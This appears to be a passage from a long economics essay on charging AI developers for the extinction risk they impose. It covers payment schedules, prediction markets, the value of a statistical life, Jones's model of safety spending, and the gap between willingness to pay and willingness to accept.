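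A long schedule also brings back the problem that payment in advance was supposed to solve, because people could die before receiving all their money. If everyone died after twelve instalments, each person would have received about $148 of the $950. If the danger is greatest in the next ten years, developers would have to pay most of the money within that time.

A developer might also ask for a credit, arguing that AI could prevent other disasters. Ezra Karger, an economist who worked on the tournament, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1 percent. That leaves roughly 0.62 percentage points for causes other than AI. If AI halved the risk from those causes, it would raise the total risk by only 0.07 points, and the bill would fall to about $18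 billion a year. But people don't usually owe money for a benefit they never asked for, and the credit would deduct the value of such a benefit from their payments.

### Whose probability, and whose discretion

Soares's argument doesn't need the word "insurance", because his scheme pays people beforehand. But an insurer has a reason to set its premiums correctly, since it loses money if they are too low, whereas if developers pay the same amount whatever happens, nobody loses money when the price is wrong. Alexander thought that guaranteed, centrally planned payments would be bad at discovering a price, and wondered whether bets on the apocalypse could do better. In such a bet, the pessimist collects money now and repays a larger sum if the world survives. Alexander couldn't work out an exact mechanism.

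Soares suggested large prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay if an event happens. A contract that pays if humanity goes extinct is worthless to its owner, however likely extinction is, so its price would be far below the true risk. Markets could still price lesser events, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control, but somebody would then have to judge how strongly those events indicate a risk of extinction.

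Another commenter doubted that any probability could be used in the contract. If a probability is a person's degree of confidence given what she knows, as Bayesians hold, there is no objective figure to write down. If it is a frequency, nobody has the data to calculate it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who did much of the early work on neural networks, told BBC Newsnight that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The wording of the question can also change people's estimates. A reader of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, which presented the tournament's results, pointed to a finding that members of the public gave extinction risks a million times lower when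 asked for odds instead of percentages. That difference would cut Alexander's $99 billion a year to $99,000. The reader didn't know whether the estimates of experts and superforecasters would shift in the same way.

All this makes the price arbitrary within a very wide range, but that doesn't justify setting it at zero. Courts put figures on pain and lost prospects that nobody can verify. To do this they need a procedure that people accept, and Trout has designed one for AI. A government agency would survey experts every year or so on the chance of particular disasters, and pay them by a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and also predicts what the others will say. Experts earn more for answers that are more common than the group predicted, and an expert who believes that most of the others are honest can expect to earn the most by being honest too. Trout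 would include the developers, who know the most, and might disregard a company's own answers when setting its fee.

That would get people to give honest opinions, but not necessarily accurate ones. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, checks its panels' predictions about AI against what happens. A Bloomberg article, published in Greek by Insider.gr as *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;* ("Will we all die from artificial intelligence?"), calls the institute's surveys the best attempt its writer knows of. Accuracy on ordinary questions is some reason to trust a forecaster on extinction, but if the pessimists are right, nobody will be left to score their extinction forecasts.

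Billing each company at its own staff's estimates of the risk would make the charge hard to dispute. Anthropic, for example, could hardly call 10 percent absurd when one of its own researchers published it. But companies would quickly learn to hire optimists or keep their staff quiet, and the public would lose some of its best information about the danger.

The commenters most sympathetic to libertarianism worried about abuse. One wrote that the scheme punishes people for harm that others think they will cause, and gives lawmakers discretion they could use against activities a free society should welcome. Another feared that anyone who wanted to restrict a neighbor's freedom could invent a cost to bill him for, as when a believer demands payment from gay people for the risk that God will send a hurricane. A third replied that the hurricane claim is a dispute about cause and effect, which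 courts can decide, whereas a man who litters admits the harm and just doesn't want to pay. That reply works for hurricanes but helps much less with AI, where people dispute cause and effect and a court would have little evidence.

The libertarian theorist Murray Rothbard would have rejected the claim. He held that a threat must be "palpable, immediate, and direct" before anyone may treat it as aggression, since vague future threats can excuse any tyranny. Yet few libertarians would forbid a woman to stop her neighbor from stacking dynamite against her wall, even if he promised not to detonate it. AI falls somewhere between the dynamite and a vague threat, depending on the same disputed probability of catastrophe.

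A published formula would leave less room for discretion but would be less accurate. Trout cites American nuclear plants, whose operators paid the government an indemnity fee based only on maximum power output. The fee gave them a reason to build smaller plants but not to run them more safely. A charge based only on the computing power used in training would have the same fault.

### A promised share of the future

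Alexander also came up with the exchange in which OpenAI responds to the bill by keeping 9 percent of the universe instead of 10. He thought this loophole made the plan almost worthless. How much a promise can cover depends on the size of the risk.

Suppose the future is worth 100 units to the people alive now, and a developer takes a chance *p* of destroying it. The developer owes them 100*p* units. If it promises them *s* extra units, they receive those units only if humanity survives, so the promise is worth *s*(1 − *p*) and covers the debt when *s* = 100*p*/(1 − *p*). At a risk of 0.38 percent, the developer has to promise 0.38 units, so OpenAI's one extra unit is more than enough. At 10 percent it has to promise 11.1 units, more than the 10 it planned to keep, and at 50 percent it has to promise all 100. In theory, then, a promise can cover small risks, but a company that thinks its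 own risk is 10 percent can't use it.

Even when the promised benefits are enough to compensate people for the risk, the developer may be promising benefits it can't take full credit for. If another company would have delivered the same future two years later, people would have received most of the 100 units anyway. The promise also has to be enforceable when it falls due, and by then the developer may be more powerful than any court.

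The closest existing proposal is the Windfall Clause, which the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford published in 2020. Basic Income Today's *How "windfall profits" from AI companies could fund a universal basic income* describes its main idea as AI companies choosing to donate a large share of their profits. Because the donation would be a share of the gains, it would not increase as AI became more dangerous.

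Alexander also saw a problem with refusing promises. If developers must pay in cash they can't raise, the scheme might forbid a project with a 0.38 percent chance of destroying the world and a 99 percent chance of a perfect utopia forever. Soares's idea of borrowing partly answers this. If utopia is really that likely, investors should be willing to lend against it, and people could get the cash this year. But the loan wouldn't show that the project is safe. Extinction would kill the lender too, so the interest rate would reflect his doubts about the company's profits but not the danger to his life.

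Soares agreed that the proposal was underspecified and said he had meant only to defend the principle behind it. Alexander's objection does not refute that principle, but it leaves Soares without a method of payment.

### Someone to bill and someone to pay

The 0.38 percent covers all AI, so the yearly bill still has to be divided among companies. Charging each company for the risk it adds could raise almost nothing, even though it sounds fair. If five companies are racing and any of them would build the dangerous system within months of the others, the danger hardly changes when one drops out, so each can truthfully say that it adds very little. But a company that says its rivals would build the system anyway can't also claim to have created the future it wants to pledge. Dividing the bill among companies according to their computing power avoids the problem of measuring added risk. Trout's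 scheme would at least produce a list of payers, because it covers every developer above a computing threshold.

A list covers only the companies that a government can reach. One commenter under Soares's post predicted that large fees would push developers into countries that don't charge them. Another asked how whoever enforced the payments would differ from a state. Soares would have people refuse to trade with a developer that hadn't paid. This requires nearly everyone to agree on who has paid enough, which again requires an official price.

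The recipients would be harder to organize than the payers, since nobody has a list of every living person. Many people have no bank account or official papers, and a parent or guardian would have to collect for each child. Governments could collect for their citizens, but some would keep the money. Trout avoids this difficulty because his fees go to safety research instead of to the people exposed to the risk. Delivery would also use up a larger share of a small payment. If it cost $3 a person each year, it would take a quarter of Alexander's $12, but less than 1 percent of the $325 that a 10 percent risk implies.

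## Pricing the risk with the value of a statistical life

Alexander's figure of $250,000 a person leaves out the value of life itself. When government economists judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost, they price the risk of death using the value of a statistical life (VSL). The VSL is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their chance of dying, scaled up to one expected death. Current American values are more than fifty times Alexander's figure.

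### From a small trade to a large number

The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example in which 100,000 people would each pay $100 on average to cut their chance of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million. Nobody in the group has agreed to die for that amount, and EPA stresses that it is also not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. EPA has proposed a new name because the old one sounds like a demand to choose between one's money and one's life.

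*Consumer Perception of Food Safety and Valuation of Statistical Life* gives the standard derivation. Suppose a woman with wealth *w* survives the year with probability *p*. Her wealth is worth u_a(*w*) to her if she lives and u_d(*w*) if she dies, when it can only go to her heirs. Her expected well-being is

p·u_a(w) + (1 − p)·u_d(w)

If her chance of survival rises by a tiny amount, she gains that amount times the difference between living and dying, u_a(*w*) − u_d(*w*). If she pays for the improvement, each dollar costs her what a dollar is worth on average across the two outcomes. She will pay up to the point where the cost equals the gain. Dividing that payment by the change in risk gives

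VSL = [u_a(w) − u_d(w)] ÷ [p·u_a′(w) + (1 − p)·u_d′(w)]

where the primes mark the worth of one more dollar. The VSL is high when life is much better than death, or when she would hardly miss a dollar. Rich people miss a dollar less, so their VSL is higher than poor people's. The formula is exact only for a tiny change in risk, because a large payment changes *w* and with it both halves of the fraction.

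The VSL measures what the person herself would lose. After a wrongful death, courts usually measure the family's financial loss, made up of lost earnings and medical costs. *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card* points out that this leaves out the loss to the person who died. Ex ante compensation goes to the person at risk while she is alive to spend it, so the VSL is the more natural basis for it.

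### What dangerous jobs pay

Adam Smith observed in 1776 that wages vary with the hardship of the work, and most VSL estimates still rest on that observation. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one kills an extra worker in every 10,000 each year and pays $1,000 more. Ten thousand people doing the dangerous job together earn an extra $10 million a year for one extra expected death, so their VSL is $10 million. Kniesner and Viscusi (2022), in *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks*, call this wage difference the most enduring measure of how people decide about their own safety. Of the 26 studies behind EPA's standard value, 21 used wage differences.

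No two real jobs differ only in danger, so economists compare thousands of workers and try to adjust statistically for everything else that affects pay. The results depend heavily on the method. *The Value of A Statistical Life in Absence of Panel Data* (2016) estimated the extra pay for fatal risk from the same workers in three ways. The first gave a coefficient of 1.04. The second, which predicted the riskiness of each worker's job from family circumstances such as marital status and young children, gave 5.31. The third, which took account of workers' stated willingness to take risks, gave 5.46. A VSL based on these figures could therefore vary fivefold.

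The risk figures can be unreliable too. In that study, the fatal risk recorded for electricity, gas and water workers was 253.4 in 2004, zero in 2006 and 34.2 in 2009, on the same scale. Wages could not have followed those swings. Workers may also misjudge the danger. Some may have no safer job to move to, in which case the wage premium reflects their lack of choice as much as their attitude to risk.

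Even a perfect estimate of hazard pay would probably understate what the whole public would ask for bearing the risk from AI. A mine needs only enough miners, so it tends to hire the people who mind the danger least, and it has to pay only enough to attract the last one hired. A frontier developer exposes everyone, including people who would refuse to work in a mine even for ten times the premium.

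### What people say in surveys

Surveys can cover people who would never take a dangerous job. Researchers describe a small reduction in risk, ask what people would pay for it, and divide the answer by the reduction. They can also ask how much compensation people would demand for a small added risk, which *Pandemic risk* describes as one of the usual sources of the VSL. But respondents don't have to pay, and few people have ever thought about what a 1 in 10,000 chance is worth to them.

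The wording of a question can affect people's answers as much as their views do. *Value of statistical life year in extreme poverty* reports an experiment in rural Burkina Faso, where researchers asked villagers to price a lasting 2 percent change in their risk of death. The researchers randomly varied whether villagers were buying or selling safety, and whether the prices on offer covered a small or a large range. The median value of a year of life was 3.5 times the country's GDP per person when villagers were buying and saw the small range, and 33.5 times when they were selling and saw the large one. Part of this difference comes from the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept, but widening the range of prices also raised the answers.

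In *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026) find that the main American reviews give broadly consistent estimates after adjusting for inflation and income, including reviews that correct for bias in the published studies. But the reviews draw on much the same kinds of study, so their agreement is less reassuring than it may seem.

### What US agencies use in 2026

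In March 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) updated its central value of a statistical life to $14.1 million for each death averted in 2026, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high estimate of $21.5 million (Kearsley, 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). HHS starts from a literature review with a midpoint of $9.0 million in 2013 and raises that figure for inflation and growth in real earnings. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

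EPA still recommends a value of a statistical life of $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or roughly $11.7 million in recent dollars according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026). But in January 2026 the agency stopped applying it to fine particles and ozone, the two air pollutants that account for most of the benefits of its rules. According to Arnold & Porter's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), EPA reasoned that a dollar figure for avoided illness and death suggested more certainty than the agency had. EPA says it will keep estimating the emissions reductions and may resume pricing the health benefits once it trusts the modeling.

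Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that EPA still counts compliance costs, which are uncertain too. They add that under federal guidance, agencies should report the range of possible benefits when they are unsure, so uncertainty is no reason to leave the benefits out. The same dispute would arise over AI, where the probability of catastrophe is far more uncertain than the health effects of fine particles. Leaving the risk unpriced would favor developers, just as leaving out health benefits favors power plants.

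The Consumer Product Safety Commission also changed course on February 24, 2026, when it withdrew a 2024 policy that counted children's lives at double the usual value (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *CPSC Reverses Methodology to Measure Benefits of Safety Regulations*). Anyone pricing AI risk would have to decide whether to value children's lives more highly. HHS also publishes a value per year of life, which is $611,000 when future years are discounted at 3 percent. By that measure, the remaining life of a person with ten years left would be valued at about $5.2 million. Compared with a flat payment, one based on years of life would therefore favor the young over the old. EPA uses one value for everyone, regardless of age or income.

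### The price for each person

Multiplying the VSL by the risk gives the price of one person's exposure. Jones, whose work on AI comes next, uses a round $10 million, which is now below the central HHS figure:

| Chance of death | HHS low ($6.6 million) | Round figure ($10 million) | HHS central ($14.1 million) | HHS high ($21.5 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $6.60 | $10 | $14.10 | $21.50 |
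| 1 in 10,000 | $660 | $1,000 | $1,410 | $2,150 |
| 0.38% | $25,080 | $38,000 | $53,580 | $81,700 |
| 1% | $66,000 | $100,000 | $141,000 | $215,000 |

At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent, Alexander's method gave each person $950 in total. A $10 million VSL gives $38,000, or about $490 a year over his 77 years. Pega and colleagues estimate the world average VSL at about $3.76 million, lower than the American one. Using that figure would reduce the $38,000 to about $14,300.

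The VSLs in the table range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million, which changes the price about threefold. The estimates of extinction risk in the previous sections range from 0.38 percent to 33 percent, a factor of almost ninety. So the VSL, despite its faults, is less uncertain than the risk of extinction.

### What Jones would spend on safety

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has used the VSL to ask how much a country should spend on making AI safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) begins with Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people cut back economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Many experts put the risk from AI at least that high, so a similar effort might be worthwhile. Jones doesn't rely heavily on this comparison, because the pandemic was short and there is little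 reason to think that 4 percent was the right amount.

His main argument uses the VSL directly. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over two decades, that would justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year, if the money could remove the whole risk.

To allow for how well the money works, Jones models one typical person who divides her income between consumption and safety. At the end of the period everyone either dies or goes on to enjoy the rest of their lives, and the more she spends on safety, the lower the chance of death. She should keep spending until the last dollar does as much good by reducing the risk as it would if she consumed it. This is the model's first-order condition, which Jones rearranges into

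s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, δ is the risk, and η is the percentage fall in the risk for each 1 percent increase in safety spending. The term *v* is the value of her remaining life divided by a year's consumption. With average consumption of $56,000, a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. Jones uses values he considers low for the other two terms, a risk of 1 percent and an η of 0.01, so 1 percent more spending would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.9999 percent. The result is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent of GDP.

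For a fuller answer, he assumes that the danger arrives after ten years, that safety spending can remove at most half of a 1 percent risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Halving either the risk or the value of life gives 8.3 percent. Optimal spending is 5.9 percent if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5 percent if the typical person also cares about one future generation as large as the present one.

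Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including risks from zero to 2 percent and VSLs from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and in 65 percent of the runs it was at least 1 percent, or more than $310 billion a year (Gilson 2026). In a third of the runs it was zero, mostly because the risk was tiny or the money did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson he couldn't give the exact number, only that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

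These annual figures look too high for the model's own assumptions. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP on safety lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 to each person, but a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. Even the first dollars, which reduce the risk most, would cost more than the reduction is worth. Yet spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years comes to about 1.6 years' GDP.

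The discrepancy seems to come from the units. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption but treats his ten-year period as a single year. Correcting this would divide the value of life by ten, which has the same effect on the answer as dividing the risk by ten. Jones finds that a risk of 0.1 percent justifies no spending, so the spending justified by his baseline risk of 1 percent would fall to zero. The 8.3 percent he gives for a risk of 0.5 percent would become the answer for a risk of 5 percent, and the lower bound would drop from 1.8 percent of GDP to about 0.18 percent, or $56 billion a year. His case for much higher spending would still hold at the 5 or 10 percent risk in the surveys of AI researchers, but not at a risk of 1 percent if safety work is as ineffective as he assumes.

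### What the exposed are owed for the remaining risk

Jones estimates what society should spend to reduce the risk, not what developers owe the people they expose. These two sums can move in opposite directions. Suppose the risk is 1 percent and no safety work can reduce it. The optimal spending in Jones's model is then zero, because the money would achieve nothing. But everyone still faces the 1 percent risk, so at $10 million a life each person would be owed $100,000. If safety work could cheaply remove the entire risk, society should do it, and afterwards nobody would be owed anything.

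In his baseline, a 0.67 percent risk remains after all the spending, and the price of that exposure is $67,000 a person. The safety budget would go to researchers and engineers, and none of it to the people who bear the remaining risk. The model also has no separate party to charge, since the same typical person pays for safety, bears the risk and enjoys the income from AI.

The two sums are easy to confuse because they can come to the same figure. In slides from August 2025, Jones says it is straightforward to justify spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1 percent of American GDP, on safety work in the United States. Alexander's bill was also about $100 billion a year, but that money would be shared among 8 billion people as compensation for a risk that stayed the same.

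### Why the rate doesn't stretch to several percent

Economists estimate the VSL from small changes in the risk of death. *The Benefits and Costs of Social Distancing in Rich and Poor Countries* (2020) puts the typical change at about 1 in 10,000 and questions whether the same rate applies to Covid policies, which changed the risk by far more. EPA's rules change a person's risk by up to 1 in 1,000 a year. A 10 percent risk of extinction is a thousand times the typical change. For a risk that large, multiplying the VSL by the risk to get $1 million gives the wrong price even if the VSL is exactly right.

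A simple case shows why. Suppose a woman has $500,000 in lifetime wealth and a VSL of $10 million, which is 20 times her wealth. Suppose also that each doubling of her wealth makes her better off by the same amount, a common assumption that economists call logarithmic utility, and that money is worth nothing to her once she is dead. The least she would accept for a risk *r* is the payment *m* that solves

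ln(1 + m ÷ 500,000) = 20r ÷ (1 − r)

For a risk of 1 in 10,000 she would want $1,001, almost exactly the straight-line price of $1,000. At 0.38 percent she would want about $39,600 instead of $38,000, and at 1 percent about $112,000 instead of $100,000. But at 5 percent she would want about $933,000 instead of $500,000, and at 10 percent about $4.1 million instead of $1 million. Her price rises faster than the risk because each extra dollar does less for her as she gets richer, and she is less likely to live to spend it. Under some other assumptions about how much money adds to a life, no payment would be enough above a certain risk.

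Paying in yearly instalments doesn't solve the problem. A 10 percent risk over ten years is about 1 percent a year, and she could be paid separately for each year. But if she saved the money, she would be richer each year and would ask more for the next year's risk, and the ten payments would still total about $3.6 million.

The sum she would pay to escape a risk, by contrast, grows less than proportionally with the risk, because she can't pay more than she has. Newbold, Ashworth and colleagues (2023), in *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic*, compared a fixed VSL with one that declines as the reduction in risk grows. Under the declining VSL, their best distancing policy cut the population's risk of death by 0.2 percentage points, and the value of each death averted was about 13 percent below the fixed rate. Their best testing policy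 cut the risk by 0.6 points, and the value of each death averted was about 31 percent below the fixed rate.

A little evidence does suggest that the amount people would pay to avoid a risk of death rises roughly in proportion to the risk. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019), on software for medical diagnosis, describes asking one expert what he would pay to avoid chances of death from 1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 20. His answers stayed within a factor of two of a straight line, with a median value of $20 million per statistical life. But at that rate he would pay $1 million to avoid a 1 in 20 risk, which few people could do, and the same work says the relationship holds only for small probabilities.

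The value of a statistical life is also hard to apply to tiny risks. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, reports the judge Richard Posner's conjecture that people might demand nothing at all for a small enough risk. In *Risk Aversion and Catastrophic Risks* (2016), by contrast, people turn down $220,000 to take a pill with a one in a billion chance of killing them. If the payment they required rose in proportion to the risk, that would value their lives at more than $220 trillion each.

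*The Black Hole Case* rejects Posner's adjustment on the ground that a death is just as bad whether its probability was high or low. That is a good reason for a regulator to use a fixed VSL when charging a developer for the deaths it can expect to cause. The charge for a 10 percent risk would then be $1 million a person. But if the payment is supposed to be one that people would have accepted, as Handfield and Pisciotta propose for the hospital visitor, $1 million is too little for the woman with $500,000.

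## The price people ask and the price they would pay

The woman with $500,000 would want about $4.1 million to bear a 10 percent risk of death, but she could never pay more than $500,000 to avoid one. Economists call the least she would take to bear a risk her willingness to accept (WTA), and the most she would give up to avoid it her willingness to pay (WTP). In standard theory, the two are nearly equal for tiny risks, so a single VSL can serve for both. In experiments, however, they often differ severalfold, so a developer's bill could depend on which one a regulator asks people about.

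### Two equations for one risk

Suppose that the woman would otherwise be sure to survive, and that a company's activity would add a chance *r* of killing her. Write u(*w*) for what life with wealth *w* is worth to her, and count death as zero. Her two prices solve

u(w − WTP) = (1 − r) · u(w)

(1 − r) · u(w + WTA) = u(w)

In the first equation she will face the risk unless she buys her way out, and she pays until being safe and poorer is only just as good as being exposed with all her money. In the second she is safe unless she agrees to the risk, and the payment has to make the exposed life as good as the safe one. With the same assumptions as before (a VSL of 20 times her wealth, and equal benefit from each doubling of it), the prices are:

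| Risk of death | Most she would pay | Least she would accept | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $999 | $1,001 | 1.0 |
| 1% | $90,600 | $112,000 | 1.2 |
| 5% | $316,000 | $933,000 | 3.0 |
| 10% | $432,000 | $4.1 million | 9.5 |

Her WTP levels off below $500,000, but her wealth doesn't cap her WTA, because someone else pays it. Her WTA still depends on her wealth. If she had $5,000 and the same attitudes, every price in the table would be a hundred times smaller, so using WTA instead of WTP still puts a lower price on poor people's lives.

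At the superforecasters' risk estimate of 0.38 percent, the two prices are $36,600 and $39,600, about 8 percent apart. According to the theory, then, the choice between them matters little if the optimists are right about AI but a great deal if the pessimists are.

### Who has to buy from whom

Each equation assumes a different owner of the right. If developers are free to expose people to the risk, people have to buy their safety, and the relevant sum is what they would pay. If people have a right not to be exposed, as McCarthy argues, developers have to buy permission, and the relevant sum is what people would accept. Using WTP to compensate someone for an infringed right treats her as if she never had it.

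*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) gave lawyers the standard way to describe how the law protects such rights, which the paper calls entitlements. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from its holder at a price she agrees to. Under a liability rule, anyone may take or destroy it by paying an amount the state sets. An inalienable entitlement cannot be sold at all. The same house can come under all three rules. Its owner can turn down a neighbor's offer, the government can take the house for a road if it pays compensation, and a sale the owner makes while drunk doesn't count.

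Accident law mostly uses liability rules because bargaining beforehand would take too much time and money. Under a property rule, drivers would have to negotiate with everyone they might hit for the right to injure them. AI developers would need the consent of everyone alive, so a property rule would amount to a ban. Soares's proposal is in effect a liability rule with the payment made before the accident.

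A liability rule doesn't require compensation to be based on WTP. Calabresi and Melamed say the state may set the value at what it thinks the holder would have sold for, which is an estimate of her WTA. In practice, the state usually pays less than that to anyone with an unusual attachment. They imagine a landowner who says his plot is worth $12,000 to him, although his neighbors sold identical plots for $10,000. He may be bluffing or he may love the place. Since nobody can tell, the government pays the "objective" value. A standard VSL would likewise undercompensate a person who minds the risk of death more than the average worker does.

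Letting the state set the price can also benefit poor people. Calabresi and Melamed observe that courts and governments already adjust compensation to serve distributive goals. A regulator could likewise pay everyone the same amount for the same risk, even though a poor person might have accepted less.

### What experiments find

In a typical experiment, researchers give some people a coffee mug and ask what they would sell it for, and ask others what they would pay for one. *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (Horowitz and McConnell, 1999) collected 45 such studies, covering goods from chocolates and hunting licenses to nuclear waste sites and sandwiches contaminated with germs. In 201 comparisons, the average price people asked (willingness to accept, or WTA) was 7.17 times the average price people would pay (willingness to pay, or WTP).

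The ratio was higher for goods less like those people buy in shops. It averaged 2.10 for lotteries, 2.92 for ordinary private goods, 10.06 for health and safety, and 10.41 for public goods and other goods that nobody trades. Horowitz and McConnell suggest that a ratio of about 7 means, roughly, that seven times as much land would stay undeveloped if the public held the development rights as if it had to buy them from landowners.

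Horowitz and McConnell found that real payments did not give significantly lower ratios than hypothetical ones, though critics had suspected that careless experiments produced the gap. Methods that reward people for stating their true price gave higher ratios, and members of the public had higher ratios than students. The evidence on whether practice narrows the gap was mixed.

The average ratio of 10.06 for health and safety is still an unreliable multiplier. It comes from 32 experiments, and a few extreme results can raise such an average. Across all goods, half the ratios were 2.60 or lower, while one experiment on salmonella produced 2,858, which Horowitz and McConnell left out. Most of the goods were also cheap, with an average WTP below $4 in 1983 dollars in half the experiments, and the ratio tended to fall as WTP rose. On the other hand, some studies discarded the answers of people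 who refused to sell at any price, which makes the reported WTA, and therefore the ratio, too low.

Tunçel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, pooled the studies again and found smaller gaps: a ratio of 3.28 overall, 5.09 for health and safety, and 6.23 for environmental goods. They analyzed the logarithm of each ratio, which reduces the influence of a few very large answers and probably explains part of the difference from earlier results. They confirmed that weak survey methods cannot explain the whole gap, and found that it is smaller when people have experience valuing the good in real markets.

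### What workers do when they change jobs

If the gap persists when people make real decisions about risks to their lives, it should show up in wages. A worker who moves to a more dangerous job for higher pay reveals something about his WTA, and one who takes a pay cut for a safer job reveals something about his WTP. Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak (2014), in *Willingness to accept equals willingness to pay for labor market estimates*, compared the two kinds of move using a survey that followed 2,036 American men between 1993 and 2001. They matched each man's industry and occupation to official counts of deaths at work. About 51 percent of the job changers moved to less dangerous work and 46 percent to more dangerous work.

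In one of their main comparisons, the VSL was $6.5 million for men who moved to riskier jobs and $6.6 million for men who moved to safer ones. When they averaged death rates over three years to reduce errors, the figures were $7.1 million and $12.7 million, so the men who gave up safety charged less for it than the others paid to gain it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The finding of no significant difference is weak evidence that there is no difference, because the estimates are imprecise. The margins of error around the first two figures both include zero. But the results do limit how large the gap could be. The preferred models rule out a ratio above about 3.4, and the simpler models, which compare one wage change at a time, rule out a ratio above about 6.5, so none of them is consistent with a ratio of 10.

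Kniesner and colleagues point out that a man who takes a riskier job may be getting more than the least he would have accepted, so his raise tends to overstate his WTA. That makes the lack of a gap between WTA and WTP more striking. But the comparison can't show how much the men who turned the riskier job down would have required, and a payment to a whole population would have to include people like them.

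They offer several reasons why job changers differ from people in experiments. Workers face this choice repeatedly, learn about the dangers of their jobs, and can move towards more risk or less. They also have more at stake than someone pricing a mug. Job changers moved from one tiny risk to another, around 1 or 2 in 25,000, whereas someone who sells a mug goes from certainly having it to certainly not having it. In an earlier experiment, Viscusi and others found a much larger effect when a risk fell all the way to zero.

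How well this evidence applies to AI depends on the size of the risk. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent by 2100, spread evenly over the years, is about 5 in 100,000 a year, close to the job changers' average of 6 in 100,000. Evan Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent within a decade is about 1,000 in 100,000 a year, far above any risk in the wage data. The other reasons apply poorly at either estimate, because people have no practice at selling exposure to extinction and can't escape it by changing jobs.

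### Why the two prices differ

Economists have not agreed on one explanation for the gap between the two prices. *Value and Outcome Uncertainty as Explanations for the WTA vs WTP Disparity*, a working paper, lists several, including the effect of income and the availability of substitutes.

The economist Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that standard theory allows a large gap between the two prices when a good has few substitutes. Someone who sells a mug can buy another, so she has no reason to ask much more than the shop price, but nothing she could buy would replace her life. On this account, a high WTA is sensible and a developer should pay it. But a small *risk* to life does have substitutes. A person whom AI exposes to an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of death could offset it by driving less or buying a safer car, and the cost of doing so limits what she could reasonably ask. Most people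 of working age could not offset an extra 5 percent chance, because they don't have that much other risk to give up.

Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, offers a different explanation. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* combines 607 estimates from 150 articles and finds that losses weigh, on average, 1.955 times as much as gains. In the model that Kniesner and colleagues use, loss aversion about money makes a person reluctant to take a pay cut, which lowers her WTP but doesn't change her WTA. For small risks, a weight of 1.955 gives a WTA/WTP ratio of about 2, which matches the ratio for lotteries but explains only a fraction of the gap for health and safety. If people are also averse to losing safety itself, the ratio could be higher, with no upper limit in the model.

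Loss aversion is an awkward basis for compensation because it depends on what people are used to. A sixty-year-old grew up without any risk from advanced AI and may feel it as a loss, while a child born in 2026 has always lived with it. If loss aversion were the reason for paying more than WTP, the child would have the weaker claim, although she had no more choice about the risk than anyone else. A right not to be exposed to the risk doesn't depend on what people are used to.

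The remaining possibility is that people's confusion about the task creates the gap. The economists Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler trained their subjects thoroughly before asking them to price mugs and lotteries, and found no difference between buyers and sellers. If confusion fully explains the gap, it should disappear as people come to understand the task. But a person who is confused about selling safety may be just as confused about buying it, so that explanation is no reason to trust her WTP. Horowitz and McConnell add that the ratio matters most in public decisions where people are unlikely to have any practice.

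### The price of a 1 percent risk

At $10 million a life, a 1 percent risk costs $100,000. If that sum is what a person would pay to avoid the risk, the two ratios for health and safety give a WTA of $509,000 or about $1 million. But most VSL estimates come from wages, and a wage premium is money that workers accept for bearing a risk. The $100,000 may therefore be a WTA already, and multiplying it would count the gap twice. In that case, the same ratios would lower the WTP instead:

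| What the $10 million VSL measures | Ratio | WTP | WTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, if there is no gap | 1 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| What people would pay | 5.09 | $100,000 | $509,000 |
| What people would pay | 10.06 | $100,000 | $1,006,000 |
| What people would accept | 5.09 | $19,600 | $100,000 |
| What people would accept | 10.06 | $9,900 | $100,000 |

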